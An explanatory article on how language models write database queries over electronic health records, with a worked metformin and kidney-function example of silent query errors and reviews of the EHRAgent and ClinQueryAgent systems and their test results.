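# Queries Written by Language Models over Electronic Health Records: Errors, Patient Safety and Validation

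## How a clinical question becomes a query over patient records

An electronic health record (EHR) is a patient's digital medical history. Hospitals store most of it as rows in a database of many linked tables. Learning something about a group of patients therefore requires a query, which is code that selects, combines and counts records, usually written in Python or the database language SQL. Few clinicians can write this code, but language models, the technology behind chatbots, can now write it for them. A doctor types a question in plain English, the model writes the query, and the database runs it and returns a number or a list of patients.

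A patient-level question concerns one patient's record, such as when that patient last had a kidney test, and a clinician can often find the answer on the screen without writing code. A population-level question combines the records of many patients, such as how many of a hospital's diabetic patients have had no kidney test this year. Answering it requires a query, which can run normally and still return a believable but wrong answer. How this happens depends on how hospitals store and label their data.

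### Tables and joins

Hospital databases usually group data by type of event rather than by patient. *ACE* (Callahan, Polony and colleagues, 2021), which presents a search engine built at Stanford for patient records, describes how these databases usually store diagnosis codes in one table and laboratory results in another, with separate dictionary tables to translate the codes. Shared identifiers, called keys, link the tables.

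MIMIC-IV is a well-documented research copy of a Boston hospital's records. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) explains that each table of hospital data has a column named subject_id, which holds a random number that stands for one patient. The patient table has one row per person, with age and date of death. The laboratory results table has one row per measurement, but it identifies the test only by a number, and the test's name is in a dictionary table.

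A query combines data from two tables with a join. For each row of the first table, the database finds every row of the second with the same patient number and returns one combined row per match. If a query joins prescriptions to laboratory results, a patient with two prescriptions and three results yields six combined rows, and a patient with prescriptions but no results is left out of the answer. A variant called a left join keeps every row of the first table and leaves blanks where the second has no match.

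Writing a correct query also requires knowing what one row stands for. When a nurse gives 200 mg of a drug as two 100 mg tablets, MIMIC-IV's detailed administration table gains three rows, one for the whole event and one for each tablet scanned. Johnson and colleagues also show a patient who had two active prescriptions for heparin, a blood thinner, on the same day. Counting rows in these tables as doses or patients will give too high a total.

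### Codes for conditions, drugs and tests

Clinicians write the same thing in many ways, so databases rely on codes. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) covers diagnoses, and hospitals use it heavily for billing. SNOMED CT is a more detailed vocabulary for clinical findings and procedures. LOINC identifies laboratory tests and other measurements, and RxNorm identifies drugs. A US government advisory committee recommends SNOMED CT, LOINC and RxNorm as national standards, according to Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), an international research network.

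A code records a decision someone made for a particular purpose. For the diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV, trained staff read the signed notes after a hospital stay and coded up to 39 diagnoses for billing. Codes also change over time. A heart attack falls under 410 in ICD-9 and I21 in ICD-10, so a query over a decade of records has to include both. *Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test of 633 clinical questions, lists both codes in one of its examples. Codes are also hierarchical. The code 250.02 is one of several diabetes codes under 250, and a plain search for "250" misses rows that contain "250.02" unless the query also asks for the codes under 250.

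A concept set is the list of codes that a query writer uses to represent one condition, drug or test. Adding rules turns it into a computable phenotype, a definition of a condition that a computer can apply to records. Callahan and colleagues give one for type 2 diabetes that requires at least two diabetes codes or at least two high results on HbA1c, a test of long-term blood sugar levels. A cohort is the group of patients who meet a stated definition.

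### OMOP, FHIR and MIMIC

Two hospitals rarely lay out their tables alike, so a query written for one will usually fail at the other. OMOP, the common data model that OHDSI maintains, addresses this with a fixed set of tables and a fixed vocabulary. Each hospital copies its data into the OMOP layout and maps its local codes to standard ones, so the same query can run at many sites. The original wording stays in the row beside the standard code, but University College London Hospitals' *Data Model Conventions* advises against using that wording in standardized analysis. OMOP also has a code for the source of a drug record, so users can tell a prescription a doctor wrote from one a pharmacy filled.

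FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is the standard format through which software requests data from hospital record systems, often for one patient at a time. Medication records in this format include a status. The documentation of Metriport, a company that supplies such data, lists the possible values as active, inactive and entered in error. A query that ignores the status column would count drugs recorded by mistake.

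Researchers build most tests of query-writing models on MIMIC, a family of databases of real patients' records with names and other identifiers removed. According to *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), the current version covers 364,627 patients and 546,028 hospital stays between 2008 and 2022. All the patients came to the emergency department or intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The MIMIC team deliberately left the data uncleaned, so implausible values remain. To protect privacy, the team also shifted each patient's dates by a different random amount, into the years 2100 to 2200. This preserves the intervals within a patient's record, but there is no current date that applies to all patients. A clinic would want to ask who is taking a drug now, but that question has no direct equivalent in MIMIC.

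### Who writes the queries today

Hospital data analysts write most of the queries that answer clinical questions. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024) say in *EHRAgent* that they built a model-based tool because clinicians depend on data engineers. For a user study in *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) recruited 14 physicians. Most of them worked with record systems almost every day, but their SQL skill was generally low.

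Researchers can wait weeks for data that take an analyst hours to prepare. Northwestern Medicine's *Research Analytics* page says the average request takes 8 to 12 analyst hours, at $110 an hour, and gives a goal of delivery within four to six weeks of the first meeting. Boston Medical Center's *Access Clinical Data for Research* promises simple counts within five business days, but tells researchers who need patient-level data to expect six to eight weeks before an analyst can begin. *The Honest Enterprise Research Broker* (Keller, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports that yearly requests at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles rose from 51 in 2018 to 121 in 2023, while the time per request fell from 12.5 hours to 9. Most of the delay therefore seems to come from queueing and approvals rather than coding. A model that writes SQL in seconds could shorten the queue, but Northwestern would still require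 approval before identifiable patient data leave the record system. These figures cover only research requests. Northwestern and Boston Medical Center send requests for other purposes to other teams, whose waits may differ.

Analysts also ask clinicians what they mean by a question. *Use of automatic SQL generation interface to enhance transparency and validity* describes analysts and clinical experts working in pairs for weeks or months to write the correct SQL, which the clinician then cannot check or change. Lee and colleagues' tool could ask the user for clarification instead of guessing. It did so after 40 of the 161 questions that healthcare professionals composed freely (24.8%), but after only 1 of the 56 that the researchers had specified in advance. The most common reason was an unclear cohort, followed by an unclear definition of what to measure.

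### A worked example: metformin and kidney function

Metformin is a common drug for type 2 diabetes. When the kidneys work badly, it can contribute to lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Doctors judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which they calculate from a blood test and details such as age and sex. Under the label rules set by the US drug regulator, the FDA (2016), patients with an eGFR below 30 should not take metformin, and doctors should measure eGFR before treatment starts and at least once a year afterwards.

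A clinic might ask which patients now on metformin have a latest eGFR below 30. The example below uses an invented database of five patients, queried on 1 December 2026. The first table lists their prescriptions.

| patient_id | drug | start_date | stop_date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | metformin | 2024-02-12 | (empty) |
| 2 | metformin | 2025-03-03 | (empty) |
| 2 | metformin | 2026-01-19 | (empty) |
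| 3 | metformin | 2023-05-08 | 2026-04-20 |
| 4 | sitagliptin-metformin | 2025-06-16 | (empty) |
| 5 | metformin | 2026-02-02 | (empty) |

The second, named labs, holds test results.

| patient_id | test | result | test_date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | eGFR | 28 | 2025-09-14 |
| 1 | eGFR | 52 | 2026-10-06 |
| 2 | eGFR | 61 | 2025-02-24 |
| 2 | eGFR | 26 | 2026-11-10 |
| 3 | eGFR | 22 | 2026-04-13 |
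| 4 | eGFR | 24 | 2026-08-27 |

With so few rows, a reader can find the answer by eye. Patient 1's kidneys have recovered. Patient 2 has got worse and should come off the drug, which patient 3 has already stopped taking. Patient 4 takes a combination tablet that contains metformin, and PrescriberPoint's *Janumet Prescribing Information* shows the same limit of 30 for a branded version of that tablet. The answer is patients 2 and 4, with patient 5 flagged as untested because the label calls for a test before the first dose.

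This query returns it:

```sql
WITH on_metformin AS (
  SELECT DISTINCT patient_id
  FROM prescriptions
  WHERE drug IN ('metformin', 'sitagliptin-metformin')
    AND start_date <= CURRENT_DATE
    AND (stop_date IS NULL OR stop_date > CURRENT_DATE)
),
ranked_egfr AS (
  SELECT patient_id, result,
         ROW_NUMBER() OVER (PARTITION BY patient_id
                            ORDER BY test_date DESC) AS recency
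  FROM labs
  WHERE test = 'eGFR' AND result IS NOT NULL
)
SELECT m.patient_id, e.result,
       CASE WHEN e.result IS NULL THEN 'no eGFR on record'
            ELSE 'below 30' END AS finding
FROM on_metformin m
LEFT JOIN ranked_egfr e
  ON e.patient_id = m.patient_id AND e.recency = 1
WHERE e.result < 30 OR e.result IS NULL;
```

The first block builds a cohort of everyone with a current prescription for any product in the concept set, listing each patient once. The second block numbers each patient's eGFR results from newest to oldest. The last block attaches the newest result to each patient in the cohort. Its left join keeps patient 5, whose result is blank, and the final line selects patients whose result is low or missing.

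| patient_id | result | finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | below 30 |
| 4 | 24 | below 30 |
| 5 | (empty) | no eGFR on record |

### The same question, answered wrongly

A much shorter query also looks like a fair translation of the question:

```sql
SELECT p.patient_id
FROM prescriptions p
JOIN labs l ON l.patient_id = p.patient_id
WHERE p.drug = 'metformin'
  AND l.test = 'eGFR'
  AND l.result < 30;
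```

The query runs and returns four rows, for patients 1, 2, 2 and 3. A clinician who asked only for the number of patients at risk would get four. The list contains three different patients, and only patient 2 belongs on it.

Researchers score such a list with two fractions. Precision is the share of returned patients who belong, here 1 of 3. Recall is the share of belonging patients whom the query returned, here 1 of 2, since it missed patient 4. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low:

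F1 = 2 × (1/3 × 1/2) ÷ (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4

Patient 1 is wrongly on the list because the query accepts any eGFR below 30, however old, including last year's 28. Patient 2 appears twice because the join pairs the one low result with both prescription rows. Patient 3 is wrongly included because the query doesn't check the stop date. Patient 4 is missing because the string "sitagliptin-metformin" does not exactly match "metformin". Patient 5 has no row in the labs table for the join to match, so the query drops that patient without warning. None of the three scores reflects this omission, because patient 5 is neither a correct nor an incorrect member of the list of low results.

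A partial repair can make a query look correct when it is still wrong. Suppose someone notices the duplicate and the stopped prescription and fixes both. The query now returns patients 1 and 2. The total of two is right, but one of those patients does not belong on the list, so anyone who checked only the total would miss the error.

Real databases have the same problems. In MIMIC-IV, the drug name is free text and coded identifiers are in other columns, according to the documentation of MIMIC's *prescriptions* table. Searching for any name that contains "metformin" would find patient 4 here, but it would miss a row with only the name "Janumet", and the FDA lists 21 brand names for products that contain metformin. Stop dates are unreliable too. Emory's *Drug Exposure* guide to OMOP notes that the end date is often empty and that analysts may have to infer it from the number of days' supply.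 The prescriptions table in MIMIC-III, an older version of the database, does not show whether someone later cancelled an order, according to MIMIC documentation. MIMIC-IV has a table of outpatient-style measurements that includes eGFR, height, weight and blood pressure, and a query that searched only the laboratory table could miss those eGFR values.

### Silent errors, and three ways to be right

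The short query contains silent errors. A silent error is a fault in a query that runs normally and returns a plausible but wrong result, with no error message. A misspelt column name, by contrast, makes the database stop and report the problem, which a person or a model can then fix.

People also get codes wrong without using a language model. According to the 2024 release notes for MIMIC-IV, version 3.0 unintentionally changed the code numbers of some laboratory tests, and the team corrected them about three months later. A query written for the earlier version could have run on 3.0 and returned the wrong test or nothing. In explaining their diabetes definition, Callahan and colleagues give the LOINC code for HbA1c as 4548-8 in the text and 4548-4, the correct code, in the query. With the wrong code, the query would still have returned every patient who qualified by diagnosis codes but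 would have missed those who qualified only by blood tests.

A query can be right in three senses, the weakest of which is that its code runs. Any database can confirm this, but it is poor evidence that the query is right in the other two. When Shi and colleagues tried an earlier method called DIN-SQL on questions about MIMIC-III, it completed 81.72% of them and answered 38.45% correctly. Models were much weaker then than they are now, but the result shows how far a method's completion rate can exceed its accuracy.

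A query can also match the question, meaning that it does what the clinician meant by "now", "latest" and "on metformin". The short query runs but does not match the question. To notice this, someone has to check the code against the question and know the tables well enough to suspect that some patients take metformin in a combination tablet. Shen and colleagues tested 22 models on MIMIC-IV and traced most failures to mismatches of this kind, particularly cohort definitions that differed from the question, for instance because they used broader diagnosis codes.

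Finally, the definition in the question needs to match the clinical condition, or a query can apply it perfectly and still find the wrong people. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) found many patients who met a careful definition of pneumonia but did not have it. The longer metformin query may also find the wrong people. It counts anyone with an open prescription as taking the drug, but patient 2 may have stopped months ago without telling anyone. It counts anyone without a recorded result as untested, but another hospital may have tested patient 5 last week. More careful SQL over these two tables would not settle either question.

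## EHRAgent and the reasons for letting a model write code

A model can also answer a question from records pasted into its prompt, which avoids the errors that come with writing a query. Klang, Sorin and colleagues (2026) at Mount Sinai in New York tested how well this works in *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*. They drew tables of 5 to 25 rows and 5 to 25 columns at random from 50,000 emergency department visits and put 32,950 questions about them to nine models. Some questions asked how many rows met a single condition. The filtering questions asked how many rows met several conditions, including at least one exclusion.

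GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, got 49.4% of the filtering questions right when it read the table and answered directly, and 77.4% when it reasoned step by step. When it instead wrote Python code, which the researchers ran on the table, its answers were nearly perfect. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models also gave nearly perfect answers this way.

Long tables caused most of the drop in accuracy. Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 95% on the smallest tables to below 60% on larger ones, while extra columns made much less difference. A model that reads a table has to judge every row and keep a tally, so each row is another chance for error. If it judged each row correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, it would get through 25 rows without a mistake about 60% of the time, and through 1,000 rows almost never. When the model writes code instead, it writes the condition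 once, and the computer applies it to every row in the same way.

The experiment's evidence for using code is limited to a simple kind of question. Each question concerned one small table, so no model had to write a join or work out which table held the answer. The researchers tested code only on filtering, with 50 runs per model, and the models are now old. Several of them also failed to return runnable code. Llama-3.3-70B had the best score for step-by-step filtering (85.8%), but its output was unusable in 98% of its code runs. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, failed this way in 34% to 50% of their code runs.

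Other work also supports letting models write code. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) compared 15 models and found that writing code often beat answering directly when the task was to filter or aggregate data. *SleuthBench* (2026) tests much newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on 1,000-row tables and gives them a Python tool instead of putting the table in the prompt. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o at reading 25 rows, but hospital tables are far longer.

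Clinical questions also tend to need several tables. Rubio Jan, Wu and Ive (2026), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Precision Querying and Retrieval-Augmented Knowledge Extraction*, avoided this by merging four MIMIC-III tables into one before asking any questions. The data for 101 patients grew to 274,022 rows because the join paired each patient's many prescriptions with their many diagnoses. One of the 30 test questions asked for the median age. Code that takes the median over all the rows gives the most weight to the patients with the most prescriptions and diagnoses, unless it first reduces the table to one row per patient. GPT-4o mini, a small model, wrote correct code for 73% of the questions and gave exactly the expected answer for 50%. Some of that gap may come from wording, since the model rephrased each result before the researchers compared it with the expected answer.

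### How EHRAgent works

EHRAgent leaves the tables separate. Shi and colleagues designed it in 2024 as an agent with four parts. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, running code or other tools and reading the results before it answers.

The first supplies background. The model receives a description of what each table and column in the database holds and which identifiers link them, and writes a few lines of notes for the question at hand. One question in the paper concerned patients with a prescription for "aspirin ec" within two months after a "venous cath nec" procedure. The model noted that aspirin is a drug, so the prescriptions table should list it, and that a dictionary table holds the procedure's code, which can be used to find the hospital stay and then the patient. Shi and colleagues call such notes medical information, but they mostly describe how to get from one table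 to another. They don't include a concept set. The test questions hardly needed one, because they used the database's own labels, such as "venous cath nec", which few clinicians would type.

EHRAgent also has a memory of solved questions and the code that answered them. For each new question, the software finds the four stored questions with the most similar wording and adds them to the prompt as examples. It measures similarity by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. When a question asked how many times a patient had a pH test last month, the software retrieved four other questions about how many times something had happened to a patient. The researchers' four hand-written examples included no question of this type. But the measure compares spelling rather than meaning, so two long questions count as similar even if their only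 difference is that one says "before" and the other says "after".

Next, the model writes Python code. The prompt lists tools that the code can call to load a table, filter it, extract values, do arithmetic, calculate dates or run SQL. A separate program, the executor, runs the code and returns the output to the model.

If the code fails, the executor returns the type of error, the message and the location in the code. Shi and colleagues noticed that models tend to respond to such messages with small edits that don't fix the cause, so they added a step in which a model first explains the most likely cause. They named it after rubber duck debugging, the programmer's habit of explaining a bug to a rubber duck. The explanation goes back into the conversation, and the model rewrites the code. The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished, or after ten rounds.

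### One question through the loop

In one of the paper's examples, the question is how much pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, patient 16992 was prescribed in total. According to the model's notes, the patient's hospital stays are in the admissions table and the drug is in the prescriptions table. The model's code loads the admissions table, keeps the rows for patient 16992 and collects the identifier of each stay. It then loads the prescriptions table, goes through the stays one at a time, picks out the pioglitazone rows and adds up the dose column.

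On the same question, ReAct, an older method that calls one tool at a time instead of writing code, had to load and filter the prescriptions table again for each stay. If a patient has many stays, the transcript of these calls can become too long for the model to read. Code can handle any number of stays with a loop of a few lines.

If every line runs, the sum becomes the answer. If a line fails, for instance because a column name is wrong, the repair step begins. In another of the paper's examples, the fault involved capitalization. AutoGen, a general-purpose agent framework, kept making small changes to the search text, while EHRAgent identified the cause and corrected the code.

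The pioglitazone code also shows that the loop does not correct possible mistakes that raise no error. The code adds one dose for each prescription row without using the row's start and end dates, so a prescription for one tablet a day over ten days would add only one tablet to the total. Whether that is what someone means by the amount "in total" depends on why they are asking.

### What the tests found in 2024

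Shi and colleagues ran EHRAgent with GPT-4 on three sets of questions. Two came from EHRSQL, a benchmark that draws on questions from more than 200 hospital staff. One used MIMIC-III and the other eICU, a database of intensive care stays across the United States. The third set, TREQS, consists of template questions about five tables of MIMIC-III data. They compared EHRAgent with nine other methods, which all had the same table descriptions, tools and starting examples. In the table below, "completed" means that the code ran to the end, whether or not the answer was right.

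| Test | Questions | Completed | Correct | Correct, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 580 | 85.86% | 58.97% | 39.05% |
| eICU | 580 | 91.72% | 53.10% | 40.69% |
| TREQS | 996 | 88.02% | 69.70% | 40.10% |

EHRAgent was clearly better than its rivals and cost an average of $0.17 to $0.60 per question. But on eICU, about two in five of its completed answers were wrong. Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 on MIMIC-III cut the completion rate by only 7 percentage points, to 78.80%, while the share of correct answers fell by almost 25 points, to 34.31%. A hospital that tracked only failed runs would have seen little of this drop in accuracy. Shi and colleagues warn that in a clinic it is generally better to admit failure than to give a wrong answer.

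They also removed one part of EHRAgent at a time to see how much each contributed on MIMIC-III. Replacing code with plans in ordinary language caused the largest loss, cutting the success rate from 58.97% to 24.55%. This extends the Mount Sinai result to questions over several tables. Without the background notes, the success rate fell to 33.66%. The notes hardly mattered for the simplest questions, but they raised the success rate from 20.00% to 49.14% on those that needed the most tables. The success rate was 42.86% without the rubber duck step and 51.73% without the memory.

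In the main test, EHRAgent stored in its memory only code that had produced the right answer, which the researchers knew in advance but a hospital wouldn't. The researchers also tried storing all code that ran, to imitate a setting where nobody marks the answers. Completion rose to 90.05%, but success fell to 53.24%. On the hardest questions, success was 34.48%, lower than the 42.74% without memory. Success probably fell because some of the stored examples were silent errors, which the model then copied.

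The researchers had also discarded every question whose reference query returned no results. In a clinic, an empty list can be the right answer, for example when no patient on metformin has a low eGFR.

The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the design is still in use. *MedAssist*, a later assistant for reading patient records, uses EHRAgent and its tools to retrieve data. *Trustworthy Agents for Electronic Health Records through Confidence Estimation* (2025) presents TrustEHRAgent, which reuses EHRAgent's baselines and test conditions and adds a confidence estimate at each step. Agents in *EHR-Complex* (2026), a current test of questions that span many tables, still run SQL or Python and read the results over several rounds.

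### Errors that produce no message

EHRAgent's repair step needs an error message to start. The short metformin query produced none, so the loop could have accepted it in the first round.

Shi and colleagues found several errors among EHRAgent's failures on MIMIC-III that can produce a wrong answer even when the code runs normally. Sometimes the agent calculated "last year" from the real date instead of the database's own clock. In another example, it calculated the cost of one hospital visit by selecting rows with the patient's number instead of the visit's number, which would include the cost of the patient's other visits.

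Stronger models haven't removed the problem. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) tested self-correction with Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model than GPT-4. Some queries failed because they named columns or tables that did not exist, and feeding the errors back to the model fixed these failures. Self-correction did not fix queries that ran but returned the wrong data, for instance because the model had confused two columns with similar names.

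An agent sees its results, so in principle it could notice that they look odd. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) describes a tool for Oracle databases that can report to the model, after a query runs, that it returned no rows instead of the expected three, and prompt it to try again. But the expected number of rows is available only when the right answer is already known, as in a benchmark. In live use, the tool has to rely on rougher checks of whether a result is plausible. Another option is to have a model review the query itself. According to *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026), a 2025 benchmark of 2,018 expert-labelled examples found that leading models detected such errors with 75.16% accuracy. That would help, but it would still leave many wrong queries in use.

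*Testimony from Timelines* (He, Subbalakshmi and colleagues, October 2026) tested the original EHRAgent with newer models on reports of side effects after COVID-19 vaccines rather than on hospital records. For each of 1,500 claims, such as that pain usually comes before weakness after the Moderna vaccine, the system had to decide whether the data supported it, refuted it or were insufficient. With GPT-5.6, EHRAgent was right 79.6% of the time, compared with 87.2% when the same model wrote a single query with no repair. Three smaller open models did better with EHRAgent than with a single query.

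The comparison isn't quite fair to EHRAgent, which had to run its own statistical test, while the researchers' software ran the test for the single query. Still, He and colleagues found that the main difficulty was choosing which reports to count. EHRAgent has no step that checks this choice, so it could count a report that lists pain and weakness at the same stage, which should be left out because it doesn't show which came first.

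GPT-5.6 gained much more from written rules about which reports count than from the loop. With those rules in the prompt, its single query was right 98.4% of the time. The rules also raised EHRAgent's score with gemma4, one of the open models, from 73.3% to 91.3%. He and colleagues could supply the rules because they had designed the questions and set the definitions beforehand. A hospital would have to agree on its own definitions before it could put them in a prompt.

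## ClinQueryAgent in the English health service

*ClinQueryAgent* (Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat tool that answers population-level questions by combining definitions already agreed in the National Health Service (NHS) in Nottingham and Nottinghamshire. The area's integrated care board, which plans local health services, keeps 16,452 of these definitions and calls them concepts. Each concept is a concept set, sometimes with a rule attached, such as a time limit.

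ClinQueryAgent is a chat window inside eHealthScope, a platform that local NHS staff use to analyse patient records. Between 26 June 2025 and 13 February 2026, 128 staff held 354 chats with it, an average of fewer than three each. The trial covered 15 practices with 148,319 patients. Nottingham & Nottinghamshire ICB's *FOI 1071 GP Practice Software Usage Feb 25* (2025) reports 127 general practices in the area, so about one in eight took part.

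The 128 users included clinicians, practice managers, commissioners, software developers and data analysts, although the paper's conclusion calls them all clinicians. Data and technology staff used the tool most, and they are probably better than most clinicians at spotting a faulty query.

An error could do more harm in some requests than in others. A pharmacist asked how many patients were on semaglutide (Ozempic) to check spending, and a wrong count could distort a budget. A practice manager wanted a list of patients aged 75 or older who took at least 15 medicines and had not had a structured medication review. A patient missing from that list might not get a review.

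### How the tool builds a query

In one of the paper's examples, the question is what share of people with "dm2" (type 2 diabetes) take Ozempic in each district. A language model called the Query Agent picks out the two medical terms. For each term, it starts a separate Retrieval Agent with an empty chat history, used only to find the matching concepts.

The Retrieval Agent's search tool returns every concept whose name contains the search text. A search for "ozempic" finds nothing, so the agent looks the word up in OHDSI's vocabularies, which link brand names to active ingredients, and then searches for "semaglutide". This returns three concepts: "Semaglutide last 3mos", "Semaglutide last 12mos" and "Semaglutide Eligible". The agent sends back only the first two. The search for type 2 diabetes returns 407 concepts, and the agent sends back only one.

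The Query Agent then writes a logical expression, which is a list of concept names joined by words such as AND. In this example, the expression is "Diabetes II AND Semaglutide last 3mos". Ordinary software in eHealthScope compiles the expression into SQL, runs it and stores the resulting cohort. The user gets a link to the results. In an earlier version of the paper, Boyle and colleagues add that users' permissions determine what they can run and see there.

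The model therefore writes no joins and chooses no individual codes, so it can't make some of the mistakes in the short metformin query. It also receives no patient data unless a user types some into the chat, because the search covers only concept names and the tool that creates a cohort returns nothing to the model. This let the developers use a commercial cloud model, though they note that building such restricted tools takes more work than giving a model a direct database connection.

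Hiding the data also means that ClinQueryAgent, unlike EHRAgent, can't detect when a list is empty or far too long, so only the user can notice an odd result.

### Tests on 221 questions

Boyle and colleagues tested the tool using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast 2025 model from Google, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. They used three sets of questions: 39 questions about patient cohorts, adapted from an earlier research dataset; 100 requests of the form "List patients who take X", where X was a British brand name; and 82 requests that staff had made during the trial.

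For each question, the researchers compared the tool's list of patients with the list from a reference query. They tried the Query Agent alone, then with the Retrieval Agent, then with OHDSI's vocabularies as well. They also ran two of the sets as one long chat, asking the questions one after another. The table gives the mean F1.

| Questions | How asked | Query Agent alone | With Retrieval Agent | With vocabularies too |
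|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 cohort questions | separately | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 39 cohort questions | in one chat | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 100 brand names | separately | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 82 staff requests | separately | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 82 staff requests | in one chat | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The vocabularies were meant to help with brand names, and they made a large difference there. Neither addition helped much on staff requests asked separately, where the full system reached 0.68.

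That score probably overstates slightly how well the tool performs. The researchers drew the 82 requests from the first 237 chats, keeping only chats whose opening message contained a clear request for a query. This excluded most vague requests, where a model is most likely to guess wrong. The reference lists also came from queries over the same records, so the score can't show whether the patients on them had the condition.

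### What a mean recall of 0.74 means for one list

On the staff requests asked separately, mean recall was 0.74 and mean precision was 0.71. A user can't tell from mean recall how many of the right patients are missing from a particular list. It would also have been 0.74 if 61 of the 82 lists had contained every right patient and the other 21 had contained none.

Some lists must have been partly right, either too broad or too narrow, because the mean F1 of 0.68 is below both mean precision and mean recall. If every list had been either perfect or useless, each would have had equal precision, recall and F1, and the three means would have been equal too.

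The mean also counts each question equally, whatever the size of its cohort, so the tool could have found much more or much less than 74% of all the patients it should have found. In the practice manager's medication reviews, low recall is harder to notice than low precision. A reviewer may notice that a patient was wrongly listed when they open the record, but they have no reason to open the records of patients missing from the list.

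### Why accuracy fell in long chats

The table shows that the Query Agent's accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.12 when it handled all 82 staff requests alone in one chat. An agent would also score about 0.12 if it kept its usual accuracy for the first 15 requests and then failed the remaining 67.

Boyle and colleagues blame the search results that pile up in the chat, a problem developers call context rot. When the Query Agent does its own searching, all 407 diabetes concepts stay in the chat while it answers later questions about other conditions. With a Retrieval Agent, it receives only the shortlist. On the 39 cohort questions, this cut the average amount of text the system processed per question by 93%. The single agent also made fewer tool calls per staff request in the long chat (2.11, down from 2.94), so it may have relied on old search results instead of searching again.

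Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, found a similar effect with the same model in a flight-search assistant. One version kept all the flight records in the chat, and the model retyped the relevant ones after each follow-up request. A second version stored the records outside the chat, and the model wrote only the filter settings. The second version got 92.3% of follow-ups fully right, compared with 45.7% for the first. When Hoang varied the number of records in the chat, accuracy fell from 83% with 5 rows to 6% with 100. A 16-row table gave much better results even in chats where a larger table had failed completely, so table size mattered more than chat length. Choosing a concept is easier than retyping a table, so these figures don't apply directly to ClinQueryAgent, but they support its developers' explanation.

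A user may get little warning of such a decline. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave three older models 100-turn tasks such as tracking warehouse stock. With the full history in the chat, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, while the logical coherence of the replies fell far less. Replacing the history with a short, correct summary prevented most of the loss. But removing all the history doesn't work for follow-up questions. In *Memory Architectures for Multi-Turn Text-to-SQL* (2026), models with no history got 15% to 19% of SQL questions right across whole conversations, compared with 75% to 86% with the last two turns.

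ClinQueryAgent keeps the conversation but leaves out the search results, which seems a sensible compromise. It scored higher on staff requests when they were asked in one chat (0.75) than when they were asked separately (0.68), and Boyle and colleagues suggest that earlier answers helped with later ones. Repeated requests may partly explain the gain. The researchers had removed near-duplicates from the 39 cohort questions, and on those the score was slightly lower in one chat (0.65) than separately (0.68).

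Few people would put 82 unrelated requests into one chat, so the 0.12 result comes from a stress test. Newer models may also handle long conversations better. In *PASK* (2026), which tested assistants in conversations of up to 60 turns, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 85.6 to 89.2 over the early turns, while the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got steadily worse.

But newer models still have trouble when a question is spread over several messages. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, took 107 database questions and had a simulated user reveal the requirements one message at a time. GPT-5.6 Luna got 94% right when the whole question came in one message and 43% when it came in several. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 94% to 42%. When the user also suggested a change and then withdrew it, GPT-5.6 Luna got 36% right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 35%.

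This matters for ClinQueryAgent because its developers present follow-up messages as a way to refine a query. A Retrieval Agent wouldn't solve the problem, since the difficulty lies in what the user said rather than in the search results. Merging the conversation into one question might help. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that search for evidence before answering and found that merging fully restored accuracy for some search methods. A user can do this by hand by opening a new chat and typing the whole question.

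### The PERT error

During the trial, a pharmacist asked how many patients had a prescription for PERT. Here PERT means pancreatic enzyme replacement therapy, which people take when their pancreas doesn't produce enough enzymes to digest food. The tool instead counted patients on pertuzumab, a cancer drug.

The search method probably explains the mistake, because "pertuzumab" contains the letters "pert" and "pancreatic enzyme replacement therapy" does not. This was a silent error, so a repair loop like EHRAgent's would not have caught it.

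A count of PERT patients was useful at the time because the medicine was in short supply. According to the Scottish Government's *Shortage of Pancreatic enzyme replacement therapy (PERT)* (2024), a national safety alert in December 2024 required integrated care boards to make local plans for patients who couldn't get the medicine, which has no clinical alternative. Phillips, McGeeney and colleagues (2026), in *Position Statement*, expected problems with one brand, Creon, to last until the end of 2026, although imports were already filling the gap. They warned that patients with diabetes who go without PERT risk life-threatening low blood sugar. Boyle and colleagues don't say why the pharmacist wanted the number. If a board had used the number to decide how much PERT to import, it would have planned for the wrong group of patients.

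The pharmacist's negative rating of the answer revealed this error. A logical expression helps here because a pharmacist who reads "Pertuzumab" will see at once that it is the wrong drug. The number alone would be much less informative, especially to someone who doesn't know how many PERT patients to expect.

### Ratings and clicks

After each answer, users saw the question "Was this useful?" They responded in 47 of the 354 chats, and 29 of those ratings (62%) were positive. Users opened the link to the results in 230 chats (65%). Boyle and colleagues conclude that most first-draft queries are an acceptable version of what the user meant.

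I would not put much weight on either figure as evidence of that.

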